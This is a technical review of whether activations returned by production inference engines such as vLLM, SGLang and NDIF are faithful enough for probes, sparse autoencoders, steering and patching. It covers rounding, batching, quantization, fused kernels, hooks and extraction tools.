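# Fidelity of activations returned by production inference stacks for interpretability research

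## How a served model computes activations and what can make them differ

As a language model processes text, it computes a vector for each token (a word or part of one) at each layer. This vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, is the token's activation at that layer. Interpretability researchers read activations to learn what a model represents about its input, and alter them to learn what those representations do. They long did this mostly in research software such as Hugging Face Transformers or TransformerLens, running one copy of the model that nobody else was using. Increasingly, they take activations from production inference engines, which serve a model to many users at once. Two widely used open-source engines are vLLM and SGLang.

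An inference engine gains speed by processing different users' requests together, merging operations, reusing earlier work and often storing numbers with fewer bits. Most of these optimizations would not change the activations in exact arithmetic, but they can in practice because computers round their results. Some also affect which intermediate values exist to be read. Fidelity here means that a researcher can treat the returned activations as the values the research needs.

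Khatri notes in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) that companies now run small classifiers on activations in production to monitor for misuse. A developer typically trains such a classifier once, under one configuration, and then runs it under whatever batch size and number format the serving software uses.

### From tokens to logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The model first looks up a vector for each token, and this vector begins the token's residual stream, a running vector to which every later part of the model adds its output. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block, and in the common design their effect on the residual stream x is:

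x ← x + Attention(norm(x))

x ← x + MLP(norm(x))

Here norm rescales the vector to a standard size. The attention block lets a token use information from earlier tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector, compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. The MLP block processes each token separately, applying a matrix multiplication, a simple nonlinear function and another matrix multiplication. After the last layer, a final normalization and one more matrix multiplication turn the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, which are used to choose the next token.

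In this description, an activation at a given token depends on the weights and the text up to that token. The formulas don't include other users' requests or the number of GPUs.

Researchers mostly use activations in four ways. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from an activation, such as whether a statement is deceptive. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a combination of a few of the many thousands of features it has learned. In steering, researchers add a chosen direction, called a steering vector, to the residual stream while the model runs and observe how the output changes. In activation patching, they replace an activation in one run with one from another run and measure the change in output. Probes and SAEs need only read access, while steering and patching modify activations in a running model, which is harder to permit on a shared machine.

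### The same request inside an engine

Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through vLLM's code as of August 2025. The engine splits the prompt into tokens and puts the request in a waiting queue. At each engine step, a scheduler selects the requests to run, the model makes one forward pass over them, and the engine appends the new tokens and checks whether any request has finished.

A request goes through two phases. Prefill processes the whole prompt in parallel and ends with the first token of the answer. Decode produces the rest, ordinarily one token per pass, and each pass computes activations only for the newest token. Earlier tokens don't need to be recomputed because attention needs only their keys and values, which the engine has kept in the KV cache. In ordinary serving, the engine computes logits from the final residual stream vector at each request's last position and has no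 reason to keep residual stream vectors from earlier layers. Returning activations therefore takes extra code, and whoever writes it must choose where it reads them.

Decoding one request at a time uses the GPU inefficiently, because it must load all the model's weights to compute a single token. Engines therefore run many requests in the same pass so that they share each load of the weights. With continuous batching, the engine updates the batch after every step, removing finished requests and adding new ones. vLLM concatenates all the sequences into one long sequence and uses position indices and attention masks to keep each request's tokens attending only to their own text. One pass can mix the decode tokens of some requests with the prefill of others. Depending on traffic, the same prompt may run alone or share its pass with hundreds of tokens from other users' requests.

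The engine can also split a long prompt into chunks and process them over several steps, so that it doesn't delay other requests. This is called chunked prefill. Under prefix caching, which vLLM enables by default, a prompt that opens with the same text as an earlier one reuses the stored keys and values in blocks of 16 tokens. The model skips the reused tokens, which saves time but means that a researcher can get their activations only from an earlier run. When memory runs short, the engine may evict a low-priority request's cache and recompute it later.

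Tensor parallelism divides large models across several GPUs. Each GPU holds a slice of every large weight matrix and computes its share of the result, and the GPUs then combine the shares, often by adding partial sums. Many operators also use speculative decoding, in which a faster draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass. The main model therefore computes activations even for draft tokens that it rejects.

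A researcher would check a served run against a reference run, which is a controlled forward pass. Khatri's experiments illustrate this control. Every input was padded to 128 tokens, and every run used the same row order, random seed and software environment, with PyTorch's deterministic algorithms, so that batch size and number format changed only when Khatri changed them. The hardware still varied slightly. Most runs used an NVIDIA L4 GPU, but the 32-bit runs of the two 8-billion-parameter models used an A100 because they did not fit on the L4. In a served run, the researcher may control none of these things. The scheduler forms a new batch at every step and determines where to split the prompt, while the operator has already chosen the GPUs, the kernels (the small programs that run on them) and the format of the weights.

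### Rounding, and why the order of addition matters

The batch can affect the activations, even though it doesn't appear in the formulas, because of how computers store numbers. A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with mantissa bits for the significant digits and exponent bits for the scale. More mantissa bits give finer steps between neighbouring numbers, and more exponent bits give a wider range.

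| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Step just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 |

Of the two 16-bit formats, fp16 is eight times more precise than bf16 but has a smaller range, so a large activation can overflow it. This happened with Gemma-3-4B in Khatri's experiments, where most of the stored fp16 vectors did not hold valid numbers. bf16 has the same range as fp32 but is less precise. In both 16-bit formats, the gap between neighbouring values widens as numbers grow. Near 100, neighbouring bf16 values are 0.5 apart, so if one coordinate of the residual stream is 100 and an MLP block adds 0.2 to it, the bf16 result is still 100.

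Rounding of this sort makes the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He and colleagues at that AI company, gives a compact example. In floating-point arithmetic,

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

where 1e20 means 10²⁰. In the upper line the 0.1 meets a number so large that rounding wipes it out, and the subtraction then leaves nothing. In the lower line the large numbers cancel first and the 0.1 survives. Mathematicians would say that addition has lost its associativity. The example looks contrived, but it doesn't take 20 orders of magnitude to produce the effect. He's team shuffled a list of just eight numbers, four values between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1 together with their negatives, and summed it 10,000 times. The true sum is zero, and they got 102 different answers, all of them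 tiny.

Normalization, matrix multiplication and attention in a transformer all involve long sums. In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, a matrix multiplication that reads the stream adds 4,096 products for each output value. A GPU divides this work among its many cores. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself, but with a small batch that would leave some cores idle, so a fast kernel may split each sum across several cores and then combine the partial results. Splitting the sum changes the order of addition, which can slightly change the result for the same token.

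According to Thinking Machines, the forward pass of a language model normally contains no operation whose result depends on which GPU core finishes first, so the common explanation that blames the randomness on cores finishing in an unpredictable order is wrong. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests returns exactly the same numbers. A user can't ensure that the set stays the same, because they control only one request and the server's load determines the rest of the batch. Engineers can write batch-invariant kernels, which keep the order of addition the same for any batch size but run somewhat slower.

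Other serving choices can also change how sums are grouped. Splitting a prompt into chunks or taking part of it from the KV cache can regroup the sums inside attention, and tensor parallelism groups the terms by GPU. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) changed the number of GPUs, their type and the batch size for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in bf16. Its accuracy varied by up to 9%, even though the model always picked its top-scoring token. This accuracy was measured after thousands of generated tokens, over which one early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning, so the result does not imply a 9% error in activations.

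A fused kernel performs several operations without writing the intermediate results to memory. It may keep those results in fp32 and round once, whereas separate kernels would round after every operation. Its output then differs from the reference run, though it may well be more accurate. Fusion can also prevent a researcher from reading an intermediate result, because that result may never be written to memory.

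### Three meanings of fidelity

People who ask whether served activations are faithful may have quite different worries, and it helps to give these separate names.

*Correspondence* means that the returned tensor (the array of numbers) is the quantity the researcher asked for, taken from the right layer, token, and point within the layer. A failure may not look like an error. For example, according to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* page, the engine can return the last layer's output without the final normalization. A researcher who compares it with a normalized vector from another library will see a large discrepancy, though both programs may have computed the model correctly.

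*Repeatability* means that sending the same request again returns the same numbers. In its strict form, the numbers match bit for bit, and batch invariance ensures that they still match when the other requests in the batch change.

*Agreement* means that the served activations are close to those of the reference run. Khatri measures the degree of agreement with a standard metric, the relative distance, which is the length of the difference between the two activation vectors divided by the length of the first.

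None of these guarantees the others. An engine that always returns layer 17 when asked for layer 18 is repeatable but wrong. A server that runs batch-invariant kernels on weights quantized to 4 bits is also repeatable, but its activations may still be some distance from the original model's. A served run's activations can also vary in their last digits from one request to the next and stay close to the reference run's every time.

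A case from the vLLM forum shows how easily the causes of a numerical difference can be confused. In the thread *Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment*, a user ran the same small model in vLLM and in Transformers, on the same kind of GPU and in fp16, and found that the log-probabilities of a prompt's tokens differed by between 0.00002 and 0.0065. A reply attributed this to the engines' different kernels. The differences almost vanished when the user switched to fp32, which suggests rounding rather than a wrong layer or weight. But the two runs also differed in other ways. vLLM processed the prompt all at once, whereas the user's script fed Transformers a growing prefix, one more token each time. The script also left the Transformers log-probabilities in fp16, where neighbouring values near 14 in magnitude are 0.008 apart, so some of the gaps are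 only rounding in the final result. The largest gap is too big for that, because it occurs at a log-probability near 1.7 in magnitude, where neighbouring values are about 0.001 apart.

Agreement with the reference run does not guarantee that the activations are accurate, because a bf16 run in Transformers also has rounding errors. If the aim is to find out what a deployed model computed for a particular user, the reference run is only an approximation of the served run.

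Some perturbations vary with server load because they depend on the batch size, where the engine splits a prompt, or whether a prefix is in the cache. Others are fixed for a given deployment. If the operator has quantized the weights (stored them with fewer bits than the model was trained with), every request uses the same rounded weights. The GPU type and the number of GPUs that share a layer are also fixed, at least on one machine. A provider with several kinds of machine may send a request to any of them, which makes a fixed perturbation look like a varying one to an outside user.

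Fixed perturbations and those that vary with load require different remedies. Sending a request twenty times under changing load will expose a perturbation that varies with load but not a fixed one. A researcher can compensate for much of a fixed perturbation by training the probe on activations from the same deployment, since the rounded weights also affect the training data. This works less well for batch effects, because later batches will differ from those in the training data.

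Either sort of difference can also grow larger than rounding error when a model makes a discrete choice. During decoding, a tiny difference may change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and every later activation is then computed from a different text. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, a tiny difference may send a token to a different sub-network.

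### Who returns activations in late 2026

For anyone with the hardware, the easiest way to get activations is to run a model with published weights on their own inference engine. vLLM has had built-in extraction of hidden states since version 0.18.0. Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that the motive was to train draft models for speculative decoding, so interpretability is a side benefit. For Qwen3-8B, extracting activations at four layers for a prompt of about 8,000 tokens produces 268 MB of data in fp16. The operator chooses the layers when launching the server. By default, vLLM saves activations only for the prompt, but each request can opt to include the generated tokens. SGLang can also return hidden states, though this setting is off by default. Separate research tools also attach to these engines.

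Researchers without such hardware can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that Northeastern University developed and runs on Delta, a publicly funded supercomputer at the University of Illinois. It hosts open-weight models, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists examples up to Llama-3.1-405B, which is far too large for most laboratories to run. Researchers write their experiments in NNsight, an extension of the PyTorch programming library, which packages the reads and changes of activations to run on the remote machine (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024, *NNsight and NDIF*). The service therefore supports steering and patching as well as probes. Many users share the same preloaded models. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, access is free, but the publicly funded machines are for research and teaching users with a US affiliation or a US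 collaborator.

NDIF describes the closed ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini services as black boxes, where users can send inputs and receive outputs but see nothing in between. As of late November 2026, no public announcement indicates that any closed-model provider lets outside researchers in general request activations. The closest arrangement is access for a few selected evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is to place researchers inside OpenAI to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

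Anthropic's terms were less settled when last reported. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) reported that the company had named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, and had said that the details of evaluators' access were still under discussion. In an earlier pilot, which Anthropic described in August, research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR analysed roughly 250,000 conversations with its models. This is usage data and contains no activations. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the access outsiders had until recently, often to a finished model shortly before its release, was too little for a serious safety assessment. Apollo has an interest here, as one of the organisations that stands to get more access.

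Existing measurements come almost entirely from open-weight models, where anyone with enough hardware can make a reference run. An outsider who received activations from a closed model could send the same request twice and compare the results, but could not check them against a reference run without the weights.

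## Three views on trusting served activations

Researchers who use served activations and engineers who build the servers disagree about how much to trust them. Some think the activations are good enough for any readout with a comfortable margin. Others want a server to return identical numbers for identical requests before anyone relies on them. A third view is that compressing a model by rounding its weights makes it a different model, so researchers must test their findings again on it. The papers behind these views mostly address different problems, so readers have to infer the disagreement.

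### Good enough, given a margin

Khatri argues from what a probe does with an activation. A linear probe computes a score from the activation x,

s(x) = w · x + b

and gives one verdict if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. If the serving configuration shifts the activation by a small vector δ, the score changes by w · δ. The verdict flips only if this change is larger than the score and opposite in sign. Since |w · δ| can't exceed ‖w‖‖δ‖, the verdict is safe whenever the activation lies further from the boundary than the length of δ.

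That is the worst case, in which the noise points straight at the boundary. If the noise pointed in a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, its typical component towards the boundary would be about 1/64 of its length. The component may be larger for real noise, because Khatri found that such noise tends to be largest along the directions in which the activations vary most, and a probe may well rely on those. Even so, changing the batch size in bf16 moved the vectors by only about 1% of their length, far less than the margin between the classes in Khatri's tests.

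The model's choice of the next token is more sensitive to rounding than the probe's classification, because the model compares scores for roughly 100,000 tokens and the top two are often nearly tied. As Khatri notes, rounding that doesn't change the probe's classification can therefore still change the text the probe is applied to next.

Khatri therefore argues that researchers can ignore numerical differences that change no decision. They should measure differences that change the generated text, using the server's actual configuration, and reject activations that the number format can't represent at all. For probes on generated text, Khatri recommends using batch-invariant decoding, rerunning the finished text through the model deterministically before probing it, or at least measuring how often verdicts flip. By recommending the first two, Khatri concedes a good deal to those who want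 repeatability.

The argument also depends on the readout. Khatri's two tasks are sentiment and spam. Safety probes must raise very few false alarms on harder material, and Khatri expects them to have smaller margins. A monitor that compares an activation with its nearest neighbours is also more vulnerable, since a small shift can reorder neighbours at nearly equal distances.

The other argument is practical. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that interpretability is least feasible for the models where it is most needed. According to the paper, earlier tools for steering and for reading predictions from middle layers assume a single device or an offline run, and don't fit inference that splits a model across GPUs and reuses a KV cache. The paper's framework works with such inference for models of up to 70 billion parameters.

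Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, report that TransformerLens and NNsight slow inference too much for production use. They built a system on vLLM that runs probes, SAEs and steering inside the server and lets the operator switch them on for individual requests. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, describe a library that copies activations out of a running engine and slows offline batch inference by 0.4% to 6.8%. Speed isn't evidence of fidelity, but a researcher who must choose between a served run and no run may reasonably accept a 1% disturbance.

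The practical argument is stronger for monitoring. Blum and colleagues point to misuse probes that Google deployed on Gemini, and to a cascade that Anthropic evaluated on production traffic, in which more sophisticated probes run only on suspicious requests. Such a monitor has to read the served run because that is the run it monitors. It also needs little extra computation because it reuses activations the model has already computed, and a separate reference run for every request would eliminate that saving.

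### Repeatability first

Thinking Machines opens its article with the claim that "Reproducibility is a bedrock of scientific progress." Because other people's traffic affects the numbers, neither the user who sent a request nor a critic who wants to check the result can restore the original conditions. Thinking Machines rejects as "defeatism" the idea of loosening the tolerance on a failing test because language models are probabilistic anyway. A tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding may also let a small bug through, whereas if results must match exactly, any discrepancy is a sign that something is wrong. Batch-invariant kernels make exact matches attainable.

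Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, take this demand furthest. Because a server also varies how it splits prompts and reuses its cache, they define determinism for the whole system. For a fixed model and deployment, two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state (which fixes any random choice of tokens) must produce bit-for-bit identical logits at every output position that both reach. The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang did not meet this standard for some combinations of model and attention kernel. Qin's team built an engine that fixes its kernels in advance, regardless of load, and wrote a machine-checked proof that scheduling and cache reuse leave the logits unchanged. The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly.

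These authors argue mainly from reinforcement learning, debugging and verification rather than interpretability. In reinforcement learning, an inference engine generates answers, and separate training software then recomputes the probabilities of the tokens and adjusts the weights as though it had generated the answers itself. If the two programs round differently, the model learns from a slightly different model's answers. In Thinking Machines' experiment, the reward collapsed partway through training without a correction for this mismatch. Training went smoothly both when the two programs agreed bit for bit and when a standard statistical correction was used without exact agreement, so exactness was not the only remedy that worked, even in the field that supplies the main motive for it.

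LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which introduced SGLang's deterministic mode, gives the same motive. It acknowledges that the mode is much slower than ordinary serving and recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Qin and colleagues add that an operator may want to replay one past request without recreating the load and cache state at the time. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* is closer to research practice, warning that progress in the field depends on benchmark scores that can change with batch size or GPU.

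The extension to interpretability is therefore an inference, though a natural one. Suppose an auditor reports that a deception probe fired on a prompt, and the developer reruns the prompt and gets the opposite result. If the server's results are repeatable, one of them made a mistake or used a different setup, and a third person can find out which. If they aren't, both may have reported honestly, and another rerun won't settle the disagreement. A large average margin doesn't help much, because the results that flip are the ones near the decision boundary.

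The inference has a gap because Vosti's definition constrains the logits, whereas a researcher may want the residual stream at layer 18. An engine that performs the same operations in the same order will also compute the same intermediate values, but copying them out requires extra code, which must not change the order or the rounding. Qin and colleagues also concede that determinism does not guarantee correctness.

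### A compressed model is a different model

Operators usually accept a quantized model if its benchmark scores or perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) stay close to the original's. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, objects that similar behaviour needn't imply similar internals. Perplexity averages over everything the model predicts, and it can stay level while many individual features change. An interpretability researcher may depend on just a few of those features, for example to steer a model or audit its safety. Duan warns that features found at full precision "may no longer be the features the deployed model actually uses".

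Duan ran the same text through an original model and a copy with rounded weights, passed both sets of activations through the same SAE, and correlated each feature's activity in the two runs. With 7-bit weights, Gemma-2-2B predicted the test text slightly better than the original did, but almost a fifth of its active features no longer correlated closely with the same features in the original. Duan simulated the rounding, covered only two small models and did not test whether the changed features affect behaviour.

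A wide margin protects less well against quantization error than against batch noise. Khatri found no consistent direction in batch noise, but quantization replaces a weight matrix W with W + E, where E is a fixed error, so a given input x always produces the same extra term Ex. Duan's explanation still involves a kind of margin, since features with strong peak activations stay larger than the error, while weak ones become harder to distinguish from it.

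Duan counts a feature as surviving or damaged by comparing it with the full-precision model. One could instead take the deployed model as the standard, because it is the one users talk to. If its features differ from the original's, the served activations describe the right system and the reference run describes a different one. A low correlation may then show only that the SAE, which learned its features from another model, no longer fits. The remedy would be to train SAEs and probes on served activations.

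Duan doesn't draw that conclusion, but it suits monitoring and investigating incidents, where the question is what a particular system computed. It suits cumulative research less well because two providers may quantize the same model differently. A finding about one provider's version may not hold for the other's, or for the same provider's version after its settings change.

### Where the views are compatible

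These views are mostly compatible. Khatri varied the batch size and the number format (16- or 32-bit), and lists quantized weights as a next step. Vosti's definition takes the deployment as given, so a 4-bit model could satisfy it. Duan's method depends on repeatability. As a control, Duan compared full-precision activations with themselves and got a perfect correlation. Without contradicting any of them, a researcher could train a probe on the quantized model that an operator serves, ignore batch noise when reading prompts, and ask for a deterministic rerun when somebody disputes a verdict.

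The views conflict in a more ordinary case, when a researcher gets activations from a busy server that has no deterministic mode. By Khatri's reasoning, the researcher can rely on a probe if measurements show that its classifications rarely flip. Someone who puts repeatability first will object that nobody else can obtain the same numbers. Under Duan's argument, the researcher can make claims about that deployment, but needs further measurements before applying them to the full-precision model, or applying claims about that model to the deployment.

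### The questions that divide them

Six questions bear on which of these positions is right, and the answers may differ between uses.

The most basic is correspondence, because a margin doesn't help a researcher who has received the wrong tensor. FlashAttention, the fused attention kernel that vLLM and SGLang use by default, never writes the attention scores to GPU memory, so Blum and colleagues had to modify the kernel to export them. Reading a value can also alter the computation. Yu and colleagues found that most of their reading points in vLLM left the model's output bit-identical, but reading queries or keys in bf16 changed it slightly because it interrupted a fused operation.

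The noise may also be larger in production. Khatri used batches of 4 to 16 inputs, while production servers may run much larger and more irregular ones, or split the model across GPUs. The margin argument holds if the noise stays near 1% in those conditions and if safety probes have margins like those of the simpler probes Khatri trained.

The dispute over compression is about what counts as a loss. A feature that correlates at 0.8 with its original fails Duan's threshold of 0.9, but a probe that uses many such features might still classify nearly every example correctly. A researcher who wants to name and interpret that single feature can tolerate less error.

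Mixture-of-experts models use discrete routing, so rounding can change which sub-networks, or experts, process a token. The margin argument would therefore need large enough gaps at the routers, which score the experts, as well as at the probe. Khatri's models have no routers, and Vosti doesn't yet support them. Qin and colleagues add that some designs cap the number of tokens an expert can take, which can make one user's computation depend on other users' tokens even without rounding.

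Causal experiments need more accurate activations than probes do. Steering and patching measure the difference between two noisy runs, and even small errors can change the result, whereas a probe's classification changes only if an error pushes the activation across the decision boundary. If an engine computes logits in bf16, a logit near 20 can change only in steps of 0.125, so a patch with a smaller effect may appear to have no effect or twice its real effect.

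Finally, checkability matters most to people outside the company that runs the model. Without the weights, they can test whether activations are repeatable but not whether they match a reference run, so they may miss a wrong layer or an undisclosed 4-bit format.

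## Whether the returned tensor is the quantity the researcher asked for

A researcher who asks an inference engine for the residual stream after layer 18 may instead receive the stream after layer 17, only the part that the layer's MLP block added, or the activation for a token that never appeared in the answer. These errors are easy to miss because the returned vector can have the right length and plausible values. Running the model in fp32 doesn't fix them, because they arise from differences between how the engine and research code organize the computation. Some quantities that researchers use don't exist in the engine or have a different name there.

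### What fused kernels leave out or split up

The attention pattern is a quantity that usually doesn't exist. Each attention block has several heads, which run the attention computation in parallel with different weights. In research code, every head produces a table of attention weights with one row and one column per token. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, 32 heads and 2 bytes per number, the tables take up

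8,192 × 8,192 × 32 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.3 GB

per layer, for one request. A model with 36 layers would produce about 155 GB, nearly twice the memory of an 80 GB GPU.

FlashAttention computes attention in small tiles, so the full table of scores never exists in one place. It loads a few queries and keys into the fast memory next to a GPU core, computes their scores, uses those scores to weight the values, adds the weighted values to a running total, and discards the scores. For each row it also keeps the largest score so far and a running sum of exponentials, so that it can rescale the total when a larger score appears. The final output equals that of ordinary attention apart from rounding.

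Yu and colleagues therefore list attention scores and patterns as inaccessible in vLLM unless someone modifies the kernel, as Blum and colleagues did. One can also switch to slower attention code that writes out the attention table. Yu's team did this to find two well-known kinds of attention head in Qwen3-0.6B, using a 17-token prompt. The whole model's patterns for that prompt need only about 0.26 MB. In a heavier test, they recorded attention patterns along with everything else their library can read, and the run took roughly seven to eight times as long.

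Saving the queries and keys and computing the attention pattern afterwards takes less memory than saving the pattern itself. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in for vLLM that works this way. With 128 coordinates per head, the queries and keys in the example above occupy at most 134 MB per layer, a thirty-second of the pattern's size. The plug-in can also save only the last token's query, for methods that need just that row of the pattern. The result is a reconstruction, so it has to use the same scaling, mask and position encoding as the engine. It also has to pair each query head with the right key head, since many models share keys among several query heads. A mistake in any of these still produces rows that sum to one, so checking the row sums won't reveal it.

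Fused kernels can also leave the residual stream split across two tensors between layers. In the textbook formulas, a block adds its output to the stream and the next block normalizes the sum. vLLM has a fused kernel that does both steps at once. It takes a block's output and the running residual, and returns the normalized vector and the updated residual. To use such a kernel, the model's code postpones the addition. A layer returns its MLP output and the residual separately, and the first normalization of the next layer adds them.

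In Transformers, the output of layer 18 is the whole residual stream. In an engine that postpones the residual addition, the first tensor the layer returns is only the MLP block's contribution. If a coordinate is 10 before the MLP block and the block adds 0.5, Transformers returns 10.5, while the engine returns 0.5 and 10 in two separate tensors. A probe trained on the summed stream would produce meaningless results on either tensor alone, and the researcher might blame quantization or batching.

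Under tensor parallelism, the same vLLM kernel also performs the all-reduce, which sums the GPUs' partial results. A tool that reads the kernel's input therefore gets only one GPU's partial output, which with four GPUs is one of the four terms in the sum. This term has as many coordinates as the full vector, so checking the tensor's shape won't reveal the error. Queries and keys are easier to get right because each GPU normally holds only some of the heads, so the returned slice is visibly too short.

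Finally, reading a value can change it. Yu and colleagues saw this when they read queries and keys in bf16, and they explain it by rounding. Without a reading point, the compiled kernel would have passed the value to the next operation in fp32. A reading point forces the engine to write the value to memory in the model's own format, which rounds it to bf16 before the computation continues. When they ran the model in fp32, this rounding did not occur, and none of the accessible reading points changed the output.

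### Why hooks can miss the computation

The standard way to read activations in PyTorch is a forward hook, a Python function that PyTorch calls whenever a module finishes. This works as long as Python runs the model module by module. Production engines try to avoid that, because launching thousands of small GPU operations from Python wastes time. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, follows the Python code once and turns it into merged GPU programs. A CUDA graph records a sequence of GPU operations with fixed memory addresses and replays it as a single unit.

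Python doesn't run the modules during a replay, so a hook attached after the recording never fires. The server still responds normally. The researcher may get an empty list, which is easy to notice, or a tensor left over from the warm-up, when the engine ran the model on dummy input. The leftover tensor is worse because its shape and values look plausible.

Eager mode, in which PyTorch runs each operation as Python reaches it, makes the hooks work again. In vLLM, `--enforce-eager` turns off both the compiler and CUDA graphs, and separate flags turn off either one, which helps identify which of them causes a discrepancy. But eager mode runs a different code path without the compiler's fusions, so intermediate results may round at different points, and a module may even return a different quantity. The vLLM developers wrote the kernel described above by hand because the compiler's version of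 the same fusion doesn't take effect in eager mode. Activations from an eager server are good evidence about that server, but someone who wants to draw conclusions about the compiled server that users talk to has to compare the two.

The alternative is to compile the activation reads into the program. On Amazon's AI chips, according to AWS Neuron's *Tensor Capture Design*, hooks must be in place before the first call to the model, when the compiler traces them into the program. vLLM Hook has also adopted this approach. When Yu and colleagues tested an earlier version at one request per second, the first token took 10 to 15 times as long to arrive as in plain vLLM. Each hook paused the model to copy data to the CPU, and the hooks prevented graph replay. Version 1, from November 2026, builds reading and steering into the CUDA graphs by default and keeps PyTorch hooks for eager mode, so those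 timings no longer describe the default configuration.

### How extraction tools get the activations out

The details differ considerably among four tools for vLLM: vLLM's own feature, vLLM Hook, vLLM-Lens and DMI. vLLM-Lens is a plug-in that Alan Cooney developed and released through a UK government software account (Cooney, *vLLM-lens*), and DMI is the library by Yu and colleagues.

| Tool | What it returns | Tokens covered | How the data arrives |
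|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM built-in | Residual stream at chosen layers | Prompt; answer on request | A file per request |
| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream at chosen layers | Prompt and answer | Inside the server's response |
| vLLM Hook | Hidden states, queries, keys | Positions set in a configuration file | With the response, or on disk |
| DMI | Residual stream, queries, keys, values, MLP and normalization tensors, logits | Prompt and answer | A database |

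The built-in feature reuses vLLM's code for speculative decoding. Some draft models, such as those in EAGLE-3, take the main model's intermediate activations as input, so vLLM already had code to carry activations from chosen layers to a draft model. Schmitt-Ulms describes how the developers attached a dummy draft model to this code. The dummy has a single attention layer that computes no attention. Instead, it writes the incoming vectors into its own KV cache in place of keys and values, and a connector then copies this cache to disk. vLLM already allocates and frees cache memory for many simultaneous requests, and it manages memory for the activations in the same way.

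vLLM expects any draft model to propose tokens. According to a comment in vLLM's source code, the dummy just hands back the token that the main model has sampled, and the code accepts only a setting of one proposed token per step. Operators turn extraction on through the same setting that selects a speculative decoding method. It seems to follow that a server can't use this feature and a real draft model at once, so a researcher who wants to study a service that uses speculative decoding will be extracting from a server that runs differently.

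A layer number taken from model code may select the wrong layer in vLLM's extraction feature. According to vLLM's documentation, a user gets the unnormalized output of the last layer by passing the model's total number of layers as the layer number. For Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, that number is 36. The numbers therefore appear to count completed layers, with 0 for the initial token vectors. This fits the 37 hidden-state tensors that ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, a comparison by the developers of DMI, counted for Qwen3-4B, which also has 36 layers. Model code usually numbers the same layers from 0 to 35, so a hook on the module named `layers.18` reads the output of the nineteenth layer, which is number 19 in the extraction feature. Adjacent layers have similar activations, so a probe trained on one may work tolerably on the other, and the researcher may not notice the mistake.

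Schmitt-Ulms and ProjectDMX both describe the feature as limited to the prompt because the option to save the answer's tokens was added later. It is less clear whether extraction works with chunked prefill. The examples in an earlier version of vLLM's page disabled chunked prefill, and the current ones don't. However, the page still has a note that it is incompatible with extraction and that users must disable it, while Schmitt-Ulms lists it among the things the design makes possible. Disabling it is the cautious choice, though it makes the server slower under load.

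vLLM-Lens reads the residual stream through PyTorch hooks, so its users need to make sure that compiled code isn't bypassing them. The hard part, as Cooney explains, is to work out which rows of the shared batch belong to which request. Suppose that request A is decoding one token, request B is processing a five-token prompt, and request C is decoding one token. The batch then has seven rows. vLLM's list of boundaries reads 0, 1, 6, 7, so B's activations are in rows 1 to 5 if one counts from 0. A tool that mixed up the boundaries would return a stranger's activations under the researcher's request number.

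When several GPUs share each layer, vLLM-Lens reads from only one, because every GPU holds an identical copy of the residual stream after the all-reduce. (Steering has to run on all of them, since each copy needs the same change.) The plug-in then moves the activations to CPU memory and compresses them without loss. Before returning them, it trims surplus rows from the end, because the scheduler often works ahead and processes tokens past the end of the answer.

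DMI reads tensors at many more points than the built-in feature does. ProjectDMX counted about 438 readings per forward pass of Qwen3-4B, roughly twelve per layer, and about 13 times as much data per token. The researcher inserts a small module at each point to copy the tensor into a separate buffer. Because the copy is an ordinary GPU operation, it survives compilation and graph replay.

The tensors leave the GPU without request or token labels. The engine can determine before each pass which reading points will fire and for which requests, so DMI queues the labels in that order, and a CPU program attaches each label to the next tensor. This keeps the GPU fast, but the labels are correct only while the queue matches the sequence of tensors. On several GPUs, DMI records whatever each one holds, along with the GPU's number. The researcher has to know how to combine the records: slices are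 concatenated, partial results are added, and one copy of the residual stream is enough after an all-reduce.

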